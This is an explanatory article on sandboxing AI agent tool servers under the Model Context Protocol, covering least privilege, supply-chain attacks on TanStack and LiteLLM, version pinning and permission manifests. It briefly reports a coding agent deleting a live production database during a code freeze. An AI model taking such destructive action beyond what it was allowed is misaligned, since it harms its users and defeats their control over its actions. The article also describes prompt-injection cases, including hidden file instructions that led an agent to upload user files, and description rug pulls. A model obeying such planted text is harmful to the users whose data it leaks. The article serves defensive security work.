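# Sandboxing verified AI agent tools and limiting what they are permitted to do

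## How agent tools run and what a sandbox changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function such as "send email" or "run query", and a tool server is a program that provides one or more tools. Sandboxing a tool means running its server in an environment that stops it from reaching anything outside a defined set of files, network addresses and other resources. Engineers do this because a tool server is ordinary software, often written by someone the user doesn't know, and a server that passed every check at installation can still become malicious later. Most of the techniques are older than language models, and web browsers and phones have long used them to run untrusted code. With agents, though, a model chooses which tools to run and with what arguments, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

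Most agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### The path of one request

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, follow a small job from end to end: a user wants an agent to write documentation for a folder of source code. The agent has two tool servers, one that reads and writes files and one that fetches web pages. The application the user sees, perhaps a code editor, is the *host* in MCP's vocabulary. For each server the host opens a *client*, a connector that talks to that server and no other. The full conversation stays with the host, and under the Model Context Protocol design a server should receive only the context it needs. The job then runs like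 this:

1. The user types the request and names the folder.
2. The host collects a list of tools from each server, here *read-file*, *write-file* and *web-fetch*, with a description of each.
3. The host sends the request and the tool list to the model, which usually runs in its provider's data centre. The model cannot touch the user's machine. It returns text.
4. That text contains a tool call, say for a web page about a programming interface the code uses. The host passes the call through the matching client to the fetch server.
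5. The fetch server makes an ordinary web request to the outside site, receives the page and returns it to the client.
6. The host adds the page to the context and sends everything back to the model, which may ask for another call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or when the host gives up after a timeout or too many calls.

The message in step 4 is small. For the file server, with the metadata left out, it might look like this:

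```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read-file", "arguments": {"path": "src/parser.py"}}}
```

This message does not limit what the server does after receiving it. The server can return the contents of `src/parser.py` and also read forty other files and send them to a stranger, and the host will receive the same response either way. Bühler and colleagues point out that MCP defines messages and roles but leaves enforcing safety to the host application and its developers.

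Where the server runs depends on the transport, the channel that carries the messages. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) transport, the client launches the server as a child process on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the child's standard input and output. Under the other standard transport, Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. The server is then an independent process that can serve many clients at once. It may run on the user's own laptop, but more often it belongs to a vendor. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so any of the vendor's machines can answer any request.

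The most important distinction for containment is whether a tool runs as a child process, which the user can sandbox, or on a vendor's computer, which the user cannot.

### What a local server inherits

When one program starts another, the operating system normally runs the child under the same user account, with the same rights, and gives it a copy of the parent's environment variables (named settings, which often include passwords and access tokens). Tool servers are no exception. Many of them, Bühler and colleagues write, run as sub-processes of the agent with its full operating-system privileges and no isolation at all. On an ordinary developer's machine, a server that exists to report the weather can therefore reach:

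- every source tree in the home directory, whichever project the agent is working on;
- the private SSH keys that log in to servers and push code;
- the credential files that cloud providers' command-line programs leave on disk, and any tokens in the environment it inherited;
- the browser's profile, often with the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites;
- the shell's start-up files, which it can edit so that its own code runs again tomorrow;
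- databases and administration panels that answer only local callers, and that often have no password for that reason;
- any host on the internet.

The weather tool needs the last of these, limited to one host. The account's limits still prevent the server from reading another user's files, or from replacing system programs without an administrator's password. On a laptop with one user, those limits mostly protect things that an attacker has little interest in.

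Abusing this access takes little skill. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes a sample start-up command that runs a package and then sends the user's private SSH key to an outside address. A user might paste such a command into a configuration file. It fits on one line and doesn't exploit any flaw in the operating system, because the operating system permits every step.

Under the same guidance, a client that offers one-click installation of local servers *must* show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. The client *should* also run the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let the user grant more. In standards, "should" lets developers do otherwise if they have a reason, so a client can comply with the guidance and still run every server with the user's full rights.

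### What the sandbox changes, and the words for it

Bühler and colleagues reproduce the code of a malicious "Google Maps" server. Its place-details function starts with Google's real address, then replaces it with one assembled from two lists of character codes, so the attacker's address never appears in the program as readable text. If the server inherits the user's privileges, the function can send that address anything the user can read. Inside a *sandbox* that allows connections only to Google's maps service and blocks access to the user's files, the function still runs but cannot connect to the attacker's address, even if nobody has noticed that the code is malicious.

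The sandbox needs a list of what to allow, and it refuses everything else. Each entry is a *permission grant*, an explicit, recorded decision that a tool may use a specific resource in a specific way, such as "the maps server may connect to Google's maps address". The list should follow *least privilege*, the rule that a program should hold only the access its job requires. For example, the maps server gets no file access because it doesn't need files to look up a restaurant.

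*Blast radius* is what remains for an attacker after taking over one component: everything that component lets the attacker read, change or send. For the unconfined maps server it is the whole of the list above. For the confined one it is the places the user looks up, the server's own key to the maps service, and whatever text the server chooses to return to the model. (That last item is a real opening, since returned text can carry instructions.)

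The containment depends on a *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for it to hold. Here they are the operating system's kernel, the sandbox software and the code that reads the grants. The maps server is outside the base, so the containment holds even if the server is buggy or malicious, but a bug in the kernel could break it.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder made least privilege one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when the concern was several people sharing one computer. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule.

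Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, explains why a sandbox lists what to allow. If an engineer leaves something a tool needs off that list, the tool breaks, someone complains, and the engineer quickly fixes it. An omission from a list of what to forbid goes unnoticed, because it permits something that normal use never involves. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to get in and staff may use only in an emergency.

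The other six bear on tool containment too, some more than others:

- *Economy of mechanism*: keep the protection code small enough to inspect line by line, which amounts to a demand for a small trusted computing base.
- *Complete mediation*: check every access, including those during start-up and recovery.
- *Open design*: don't rely on attackers being ignorant of how the mechanism works.
- *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, require two keys held by different parties.
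- *Least common mechanism*: share as little machinery as possible between users, since anything shared can leak.
- *Psychological acceptability*: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings, not absolute rules. Their glossary also defines *confinement* as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it, which is almost exactly the problem of agent tools.

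### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

A system can record who may use what in two ways. With an *access control list*, each resource has a list of the parties allowed to use it, and the system checks whether the requester is on that list. With *capabilities*, the requester holds an unforgeable ticket for each resource, and the system checks only the ticket, as a lock opens to any matching key. Ordinary file permissions are a kind of access control list. A tool that inherits the developer's account therefore gets broad access, because the system treats its requests as the developer's, and the developer is on nearly every list.

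*The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, illustrates a further weakness of lists with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

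A *confused deputy* is a program tricked like this into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy argued that the compiler went wrong because it held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one a given write relied on. Checking file names in the compiler would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Capabilities help because the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it.

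The *read-file* request shown earlier has the same problem as the compiler. It carries a path, which is only a name, and the server opens that path with whatever rights it inherited. If a web page has led the model to request the SSH key, even a non-malicious file server will fetch it. A sandbox that exposes only the project folder partly achieves Hardy's remedy, because the key's path does not exist inside it.

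### Three questions that people run together

*Verification* checks whether a tool is what it claims to be. Its methods include code review, scanning, signatures and provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of which source and build system produced a package. *Containment* limits what the tool can reach, whatever it turns out to be. In *supervision*, a person or another program reviews a particular action before a genuine tool takes it, to judge whether the action is wise even though it is permitted.

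A signature identifies who published a tool's code, not how much of the disk the tool needs, so it doesn't justify wide access, though people often treat it as if it does. Sandboxing also has a limit, because access control cannot prevent misuse that stays within the policy, as Bühler and colleagues state plainly. Among the incidents they recount is a coding agent that deleted a live production database on Replit, a programming platform, during a code freeze. The agent had access to the database, and a sandbox that granted the same access would have allowed the deletion. Such misuse doesn't require an attacker, since a model may choose an action its user never intended, as Red Hat warns.

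Withholding access to the production database would have saved it. This works whenever the job doesn't need that access, but jobs that do need it are harder to protect against.

### The two parts of a tool's authority

A tool's authority consists of what its process can access on the machine where it runs and what its credentials allow it to do elsewhere. A local server usually has both. Under the March 2025 authorization text, which *Model Context Protocol in OCaml* reproduces, stdio servers are to take their credentials from the environment, so the process receives the token for an outside service along with everything else it inherits.

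A process sandbox limits only the first part directly.

| Tool server | What its process can touch on the user's machine | What its credentials allow elsewhere | What a sandbox on that machine limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local file reader, no credentials | Every file and host open to the user | Nothing | Nearly all of its authority |
| Local server for a code-hosting site, with a token | The same | Any action the token covers, on any repository it covers | Files and other hosts, but not what the server does at the code host |
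| Vendor's mail server, reached over HTTP | Nothing directly | Reading and sending mail, as far as its token allows | Nothing |

The middle row is the one people misunderstand. Suppose the code-hosting server runs in an excellent sandbox, with no files and one permitted destination, but its token covers all of a company's private repositories. An attacker who takes over the server can't read the SSH keys, but can still copy or delete every repository, because those requests go to the permitted destination with a valid token, as the user's do. Model Context Protocol's guidance describes how such tokens come about. A server advertises every scope (category of access, such as all files or all administration) it supports, and the client requests them all. Anyone who steals the token can then use it to access services unrelated to the task.

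The sandbox can limit this second part indirectly, by hiding credentials that belong to other programs and blocking access to services the tool doesn't need. But it can't limit what the tool's own token allows at the service the tool exists to call. Reducing that part of the blast radius requires a token with fewer permissions, and the service that accepts the token has to enforce them.

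## Why a tool that passed its checks can still be compromised

Sandboxes and narrow grants take work to set up, but two attacks in the spring of 2026 are reasons to use them even when an engineer has read a tool's code and checked its signature. In March, attackers published credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many AI applications use to call language models. The company that first reported them had received one through an MCP server. In May, attackers did much the same to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, and the malicious packages carried valid cryptographic proof of their origin.

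### What each check establishes

Most tool servers rely on dozens of packages, called dependencies, that other people write and update. An engineer who checks a server therefore needs to know both whether the server passed and which code the check covered.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A reviewer found nothing wrong in the source code | Flaws the reviewer missed, the dependencies, and whether the published package matches the source |
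| Scanning | The code matches no known flaw or malicious pattern | New malware, disguised code and undiscovered flaws |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed exactly this package | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the key |
| Provenance attestation | A particular build system made the package from a particular source | Whether an attacker's code was running inside the build |
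| Registry listing | The package met the registry's rules for entry | Whatever the rules don't cover, often including later versions |

Registry rules vary the most. Docker (2025) ties every server it builds for its MCP catalogue to a specific Git commit, a fixed snapshot of the source code, so users can find out exactly which source a server came from. Registries are also targets. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a flaw in the Smithery registry that exposed tokens that gave control over more than 3,000 hosted servers.

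### TanStack: valid attestations on malicious packages

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. One of the packages has more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). The code ran as soon as someone installed an affected version. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and access tokens, then tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained.

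InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises TanStack's postmortem of the attack. A misconfigured workflow ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's privileges, and that code altered a cache that the release process later loaded. The attackers' code then ran inside the release process and took the short-lived token that identified the job to npm, the JavaScript package registry. This let the attackers publish under TanStack's name without stealing a publishing password.

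Because all of this happened inside TanStack's real release process, the provenance attestations were valid. They pointed to the right repository, workflow and build system. The security firm StepSecurity described them as meeting "Build Level 3" of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the standard that grades how far users can rely on a build.

SLSA disputed that in a published reply. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, at which a hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the record of it. Level 2 does stop an impostor who uploads a lookalike package but can't show that it came from the genuine repository. Level 3 adds isolation, which SLSA spells out in three requirements:

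- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as its signing key.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of the next.

The TanStack attack violated all three, and SLSA argues that a platform meeting them would have prevented it. That seems right, and it is a good reason for maintainers to change platforms. But few of the people installing TanStack that evening could have used this to protect themselves because, as SLSA concedes, the package would have passed even if a user had checked for the expected builder, repository and workflow. Level 3 also establishes only that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package, not that the code isn't malicious.

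The attackers exposed themselves by mistake when their malware broke TanStack's tests. As a result, the workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure, which standard verification tools don't check for. Outside researchers reported the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring had not detected it, and the project acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the tests had passed.

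Twenty minutes was still long enough for some users to be compromised. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, reports that the malicious code first ran on the company's build machines at 19:21, a minute after the attack began. The company replaced every credential it thought the malware had taken, but it missed one. Attackers used that credential to copy all the company's repositories, including private ones, and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Neither its own investigation nor an outside one found changes to the code it delivers to users.

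### LiteLLM: malware through a scanner and an MCP server

The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that developers run to find vulnerabilities in their software. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's developer Aqua Security, describes how attackers obtained a privileged token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all of them. On March 19 the attackers published a malicious release and redirected existing version labels to malicious code. The malware ran alongside or just before the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to each redirected label.

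LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its release process without fixing which version to use. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes the project's understanding that every step of the process shared one environment, and that the malicious scanner could read the credentials for publishing releases from its environment variables. A scanner needs access to code but not to publishing credentials, so this was a failure of least privilege as much as of verification.

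On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the Python package registry. The project found no malicious code in its main source branch, so a reviewer who read the source on GitHub that day would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer who compared the package with the repository would have had reason to be suspicious. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), published the same day, noted that the repository had no release matching the new version.

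FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is an engineer's account of how a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory froze under some 11,000 processes. The engineer's code editor, Cursor, had automatically started an MCP server made by FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools. The server needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so the program that launched it downloaded the newest one, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. Loading the server was enough to run the malware, and nobody had to trick a language model. The engineer noticed only because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself.

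PyPI blocked both malicious versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM, or 46 minutes, according to FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in that time. Download counts overstate the number of victims because mirror sites copy every package automatically, as a commenter points out in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?*. Still, FutureSearch attributes 23,142 downloads of the second version to pip, the standard installer. It also found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency would have accepted a malicious version.

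According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official LiteLLM container image were unaffected because the image pins each dependency to an exact version.

### Corelight: a pinned server that kept changing

Pinning looks like the obvious remedy, and many administrators believe they already do it. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight tested that belief in the company's lab, and *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results.

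In the lab, AI coding assistants on an administrator's workstation started several MCP servers. In one week those servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Every configuration entry named an exact release or commit, but one server still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, without anyone touching its configuration. The server's own version number stayed the same while 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

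The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. The server had a lock file listing the exact version and cryptographic hash of every dependency, but uvx used the package's looser list of requirements instead, so each time it rebuilt the server's environment it installed whatever versions the registry offered at that moment. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an earlier build, but uvx's cache still held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

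By a rough estimate, that caching makes a server much less likely to pick up a poisoned dependency. Suppose the dependency is available for 46 minutes, as LiteLLM was. A server that rebuilds at a random moment once every two days has a 1.6% chance of rebuilding in that window, compared with about 74% for a server that fetches its dependencies at each of 162 evenly spaced starts a week.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installations of 23 would pull dependencies from a public registry, some at every launch and others at every install or image build. The sample is small and not random, and the study measured exposure to an attack rather than actual attacks. But Lagermann says that every administrator he has asked was running at least one server with the problem. After he notified maintainers and hosting services, one vendor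 began completely repackaging its server, and a company that hosts an exchange for AI agents changed its review process.

Corelight used a stricter method to keep five servers from changing. It pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and every time the installed packages matched the list from installation day.

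The drawback of freezing software is that it becomes outdated. On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, including some that were important for security. Somebody has to keep reviewing and replacing them. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night, but most users of a free weather tool won't do that much.

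### Honest programs with flaws

Old packages matter because a tool can be dangerous even if its author isn't malicious. It may have a flaw that reviewers and scanners both missed, and an attacker who exploits that flaw gains whatever access the tool has.

The reference Git server for MCP has a setting meant to keep it inside one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that, until the release of October 28, 2026, a nested `.git` file could let the server reach outside that repository. An engineer who had reviewed the server, frozen its version and relied on the setting would have kept the flaw. Similarly, mcp-remote, a package with more than 558,000 downloads, had a flaw that allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code (tianpan.co).

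Experienced developers make such mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder.

Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install discontinued MCP servers that appear in their training data, and that nobody is fixing those servers' serious flaws.

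Freezing a version therefore keeps out malware added in later releases, but it also keeps any bugs that version already has. As a compromise, LiteLLM's developers have chosen to wait before adopting a new version in their own build process. Even a one-day wait would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases, though it would also have delayed any urgent fix by a day.

### Local tools and remote tools

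According to Anthropic, the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval, whereas a user who runs a tool on a machine they control can read its code, pin its version and know that it won't change. Corelight's results weaken the claim about local tools, because a local tool stays the same only if the user has also pinned everything it depends on.

A poisoned dependency in a remote server can't read the files on a user's laptop, and the operator can audit a single copy instead of hoping that every user has a clean one. FutureSearch moved its own server off users' machines for these reasons after the LiteLLM attack. However, the user can no longer inspect the tool and has to trust the operator with whatever the agent sends to the tool.

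Anthropic reviews the remote tools in its own directory on an ongoing basis. It advises treating any others as untrusted and running them first on fake data, where a malicious tool can do little harm. This test catches a tool that is malicious from the start, but a tool will pass if its operator waits a month before adding malicious code.

### Tool integrity, stated formally

An operator can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The model reads descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so the operator can replace a harmless description with one containing instructions to the model. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

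Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a property, *tool integrity*, that rules it out. Let def(*t*) be the definition of tool *t*, which in MCP consists of its name, its description and the format of its inputs. A system has tool integrity if, in every possible sequence of events and for every call *i* to a tool *t* in that sequence,

$$\mathrm{def}_i(t) = \mathrm{def}_{\mathrm{approved}}(t)$$

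The tool's definition at each call must be identical to the one the user approved. A client can enforce this with little computation. When the user approves the tool, the client computes a cryptographic hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that in practice no other text will share. Before each call, it hashes the current definition and refuses the call if the two hashes differ.

Refusals would not be rare, and most would not indicate an attack. *MCP Servers Change Under You* (Dubey, 2026), a practitioner's account from a web agency that runs much of its work through MCP servers, describes tools disappearing or changing their descriptions and input formats without notice during normal operation. So a client that enforces the property also needs a sensible way to ask for approval again after an update.

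The larger problem is that the definition only describes the tool, and the code behind it can change while the description stays the same. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge this and list verifying what a tool actually does, which they call semantic integrity, as an open problem. In the LiteLLM case, the malware ran when the editor loaded the server. It needed neither a changed definition nor a tool call, so tool integrity would have held throughout the attack.

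A stronger property would replace the definition with the code:

$$\mathrm{code}_i(t) = \mathrm{code}_{\mathrm{approved}}(t)$$

Here code(*t*) includes every dependency, and the condition has to hold whenever the server starts, not only when the agent calls a tool. Judging by their lists of installed packages, Corelight's five frozen servers came close to meeting it. A client cannot check whether a remote server meets it. Acharya and Gupta propose that each server publish a record that includes a hash of its dependencies, signed with the server's own key, but a dishonest operator could sign a false record. They have not built or tested the design.

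Even the stronger property does not guarantee that the approved code was good. If a tool had a flaw when it was approved, it has the same flaw at every later call, and the property still holds. The property also does not cover the data a tool returns. Unchanged code that fetches a web page can return different text tomorrow, including instructions planted for the model.

### How small risks add up

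Someone who uses a single well-checked tool might reasonably accept the risk. Agents usually have many. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, and each has a 1% chance per year of compromise after it has passed its checks. If the tools are independent, the chance that all 20 stay clean for a year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, and the chance of at least one compromise is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

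or about 18%. Over three years it rises to about 45%.

The 1% is an assumption. Google Cloud reports that open-source supply-chain compromises grew in volume and impact in 2025 and early 2026, but a count of incidents doesn't give a yearly rate for one tool. The rate surely differs between a large vendor's server and a hobbyist's abandoned one.

Treating the tools' risks as independent is also a simplification, because tools share dependencies. In September 2025, attackers compromised a group of popular npm packages, and the official MCP software kit for TypeScript depended on them indirectly. A quick scan described in Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found a significant share of npm-based MCP servers at risk. If all 20 tools always failed together, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be only 1%, but all 20 would be compromised. However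 the risks are related, that chance lies between 1% and 20%, and the average number of compromised tools per year is 0.2. Because the average stays the same, shared dependencies make years with a compromise rarer but increase the number of tools compromised in those years.

### Whether better checks would make sandboxing unnecessary

The case for relying on verification is stronger than these failures may suggest. A build platform that met SLSA's Level 3 would have blocked the TanStack attack. Pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's container users. SLSA also describes independent rebuilders, who build a package from the same source on their own machines. If builds are reproducible, a poisoned package would not match the rebuilders' clean copy.

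Each of these closes one route, but attackers have moved on to others. FutureSearch argued that "trusted publishing" would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads only from a project's designated build workflow, so a stolen password is useless. Seven weeks after the LiteLLM attack, attackers compromised TanStack, which used trusted publishing, by taking over the workflow itself.

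Checking a tool also brings in more software that has to be trustworthy. Attackers got into LiteLLM through a security scanner the project was running. Afterwards, the project concluded that its checks needed containment too, and separated its tests, scans and publishing into isolated environments.

In the calculation above, halving the yearly risk per tool to 0.5% still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one compromise among 20 independent tools. To lower that chance to 1%, verification would have to reduce the risk per tool to about 0.05%, a twentieth of the original risk. A sandbox like the one around the malicious maps server could have stopped the LiteLLM malware from reading the user's SSH keys and contacting the attackers' collection address. The sandbox would have to enclose the installer as well as the server, since TanStack's malware ran during installation.

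### Whether sandboxing would make checks unnecessary

If a sandbox can contain even malicious tools, checking a tool before installing it is almost unnecessary when the tool has no credentials, private data or network access. However, the text it returns can still mislead the model.

Most useful tools need access that an attacker would want. A mail server, for example, has to read mail. Anthropic describes a case where instructions hidden in a file led its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox permitted the connection because Cowork can't work without reaching Anthropic's servers. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A malicious tool with the same permitted connection could send data out the same way.

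Some tools run without a sandbox. Anthropic first ran users' local MCP servers inside Cowork's virtual machine, then moved them out, partly because some have to interact with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which local servers to allow, so much of the security depends on how well administrators check them, as it does with remote servers.

The sandbox also needs checking, because it is part of the trusted computing base, which no other layer contains. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, but a proxy it had written itself failed.

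*MCP04:2025* (2025), from the security organisation OWASP, recommends both kinds of defence for MCP: scanning and signed attestations, and restricted file and network access. An engineer with limited time can divide effort between them according to the access each tool needs. A unit converter needs a tight sandbox and hardly any review, because it can do its job with access to almost nothing. For a tool that reads a company's mail, careful checking and a token with narrow permissions matter more, because any sandbox has to let the tool read the mail.

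## Finding out what a tool needs and writing its permissions

Before a tool can be limited to the access it needs, someone has to work out what that access is. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require servers to list the access they need, so this work often falls to whoever installs the tool. The result is usually a *manifest*, a file shipped with a tool server that declares the kinds of access the server needs. If the manifest allows too much, an attacker can use the excess, and if it allows too little, the tool breaks. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes excessive permissions among 38 threats to MCP systems, all of which someone had already carried out in a laboratory or in real use.

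### The procedure

Take a server that sends email through a provider's web service. An engineer can write its permissions in five steps:

1. *List the functions.* The server offers one tool, `send_email`, which can optionally attach a file.
2. *Trace the resources each function uses.* Sending a message takes a connection to the provider and a key that identifies the account. An attachment also takes a file.
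3. *Declare the kinds of access.* Here they are outgoing network connections, environment variables (where the key is stored) and file reading.
4. *Narrow each kind to named resources.* The server gets one host, two variables and one folder.
5. *Refuse everything else.* The engineer then runs every function once under these limits, to check that each still works.

Step 5 depends on what the sandbox does when nobody has written any limits. ToolHive, Stacklok's program for running MCP servers in containers, takes a server's limits from a permission profile. According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, it uses the profile the user supplies or, if there is none, the registry's default for that server. If neither exists, it uses a built-in profile that permits web connections to any outside host. An engineer who installs an email tool that isn't in the registry and writes no profile therefore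 allows it to send data almost anywhere.

### AgentBound's vocabulary and manifest

AgentBound, Bühler and colleagues' system, implements steps 3 to 5 in software. It needs a fixed vocabulary so that every developer uses the same words for the same kind of access.

To get one, the researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, such as medical reporting and route planning, and matched each use to the Android permissions it would require. Android's list is long and well documented, but most MCP servers run on desktop computers. The researchers therefore compared the result with the privacy controls in macOS. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, such as access to body sensors, and merged near-duplicates, such as precise and approximate location. Finally they added environment variables, control of other processes and the clipboard. The finished vocabulary has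 18 kinds of access:

- *files*: read, write, delete;
- *system*: read environment variables, set them, run commands, list or stop other processes;
- *network*: make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth;
- *peripherals*: camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture;
- *other*: location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to it.

An AgentBound manifest contains a short English description of the server and a list of entries from this vocabulary. For the web-fetching server in the documentation job described earlier, the list has one entry, `mcp.ac.network.client`, which means outgoing network access.

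That entry alone doesn't allow any connection. When the agent first runs, it has to turn each declared capability into a *runtime permission*, which names a particular resource. "Network client" becomes access to one documentation site, "read files" becomes read-only access to the source code folder, and "write files" becomes access to a single README file. The user approves each one. If the agent then tries to add a permission the manifest doesn't cover, such as access to an environment variable, AgentBound aborts the run.

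Some permissions never change, such as access to the only service a tool calls, and developers can write these into the manifest in advance. Others, such as access to the folder for today's job, need approval at each run. AgentBound enforces the permissions by running the server in a container, which adds less than a millisecond to a typical operation.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that Android's approach carries over. A phone's operating system checks permissions at well-defined points, but the resources behind MCP servers vary so much in meaning and detail that no single permission interface can cover them all. AgentBound's vocabulary has this gap because it describes the user's machine and has no entry for "delete a repository" or "change a customer's record". AgentBound can limit a reporting tool to one database server, but, as *MAP* (2026)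 points out, the tool's account there may still be able to modify the data.

Even on the user's machine, one entry can permit more than its wording shows. When the researchers had a language model write manifests using Android's full permission vocabulary, a few servers appeared to need access to text messages or the camera. Those servers ran a command that controls a phone plugged into the computer. The correct entry in AgentBound's vocabulary is "run commands", but a user can't tell from it that the tool can read their text messages.

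### The intersection rule

Under AgentBound, a server can use a resource only if both the manifest and the user allow it. Let *D* be everything covered by the declared kinds of access, and *G* everything the user has granted. The tool's effective permissions *E* are then at most the intersection of the two:

$$E \subseteq D \cap G$$

For the fetch server, *D* contains every possible outgoing connection and *G* contains one site, so *E* contains at most that site. If the user also approves a folder by mistake, *E* stays the same, because *D* contains no files. *E* may be smaller than the intersection of *D* and *G*, because the operating system can still refuse access, for example to a file the user's own account can't open.

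A tool therefore gets permissions it doesn't need only if the developer declares them and the user grants them. This protection disappears if the user approves everything in the manifest. But the tool breaks if either the developer or the user leaves out a permission it needs.

Acharya and Gupta state a similar rule for a whole agent and call it *privilege boundedness*. At every step *i*, the effective permissions of agent *a* must satisfy

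$$\mathrm{eff}_i(a) \subseteq \mathrm{cap}(a) \cap \bigcup_{t \in \mathrm{active}_i(a)} \mathrm{perm}(t)$$

Here cap(*a*) is what the agent has been granted, and perm(*t*) is what tool *t* declares. The large union sign combines the permissions of all the tools the agent is using at that step. The rule allows an agent to read a private file and then email it if both tools are active and the agent has the capabilities to use them, because the union includes both tools' permissions. Acharya and Gupta nonetheless present the rule as a defence against chaining, in which harmless calls like these add up to a harmful result.

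### What popular servers need

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars on the PulseMCP directory and managed to download 296. A language model read each server's code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, and a stronger model merged the drafts into one. According to these generated manifests:

| Kind of access | Share of the 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
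| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

Very few servers needed access to peripherals or control of other processes, so an engineer could deny most tools most of the permissions in the vocabulary without breaking anything. About 50 of the 296 servers could run without outgoing network access, and about half could run without writing files.

At least 57.2% of the servers need both outgoing network access and file reading, since the shares for the two add up to 157.2%. Together, they are enough to steal a file. A manifest that only lists kinds of access would not prevent this. Step 4 protects against it by limiting the tool to one folder and one host.

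### How accurate the generated manifests are

Generating each manifest cost about 17 cents. The researchers spent $99.25 to produce two for each of the 296 servers, one in AgentBound's vocabulary and one in Android's. They then tested the manifests in two ways.

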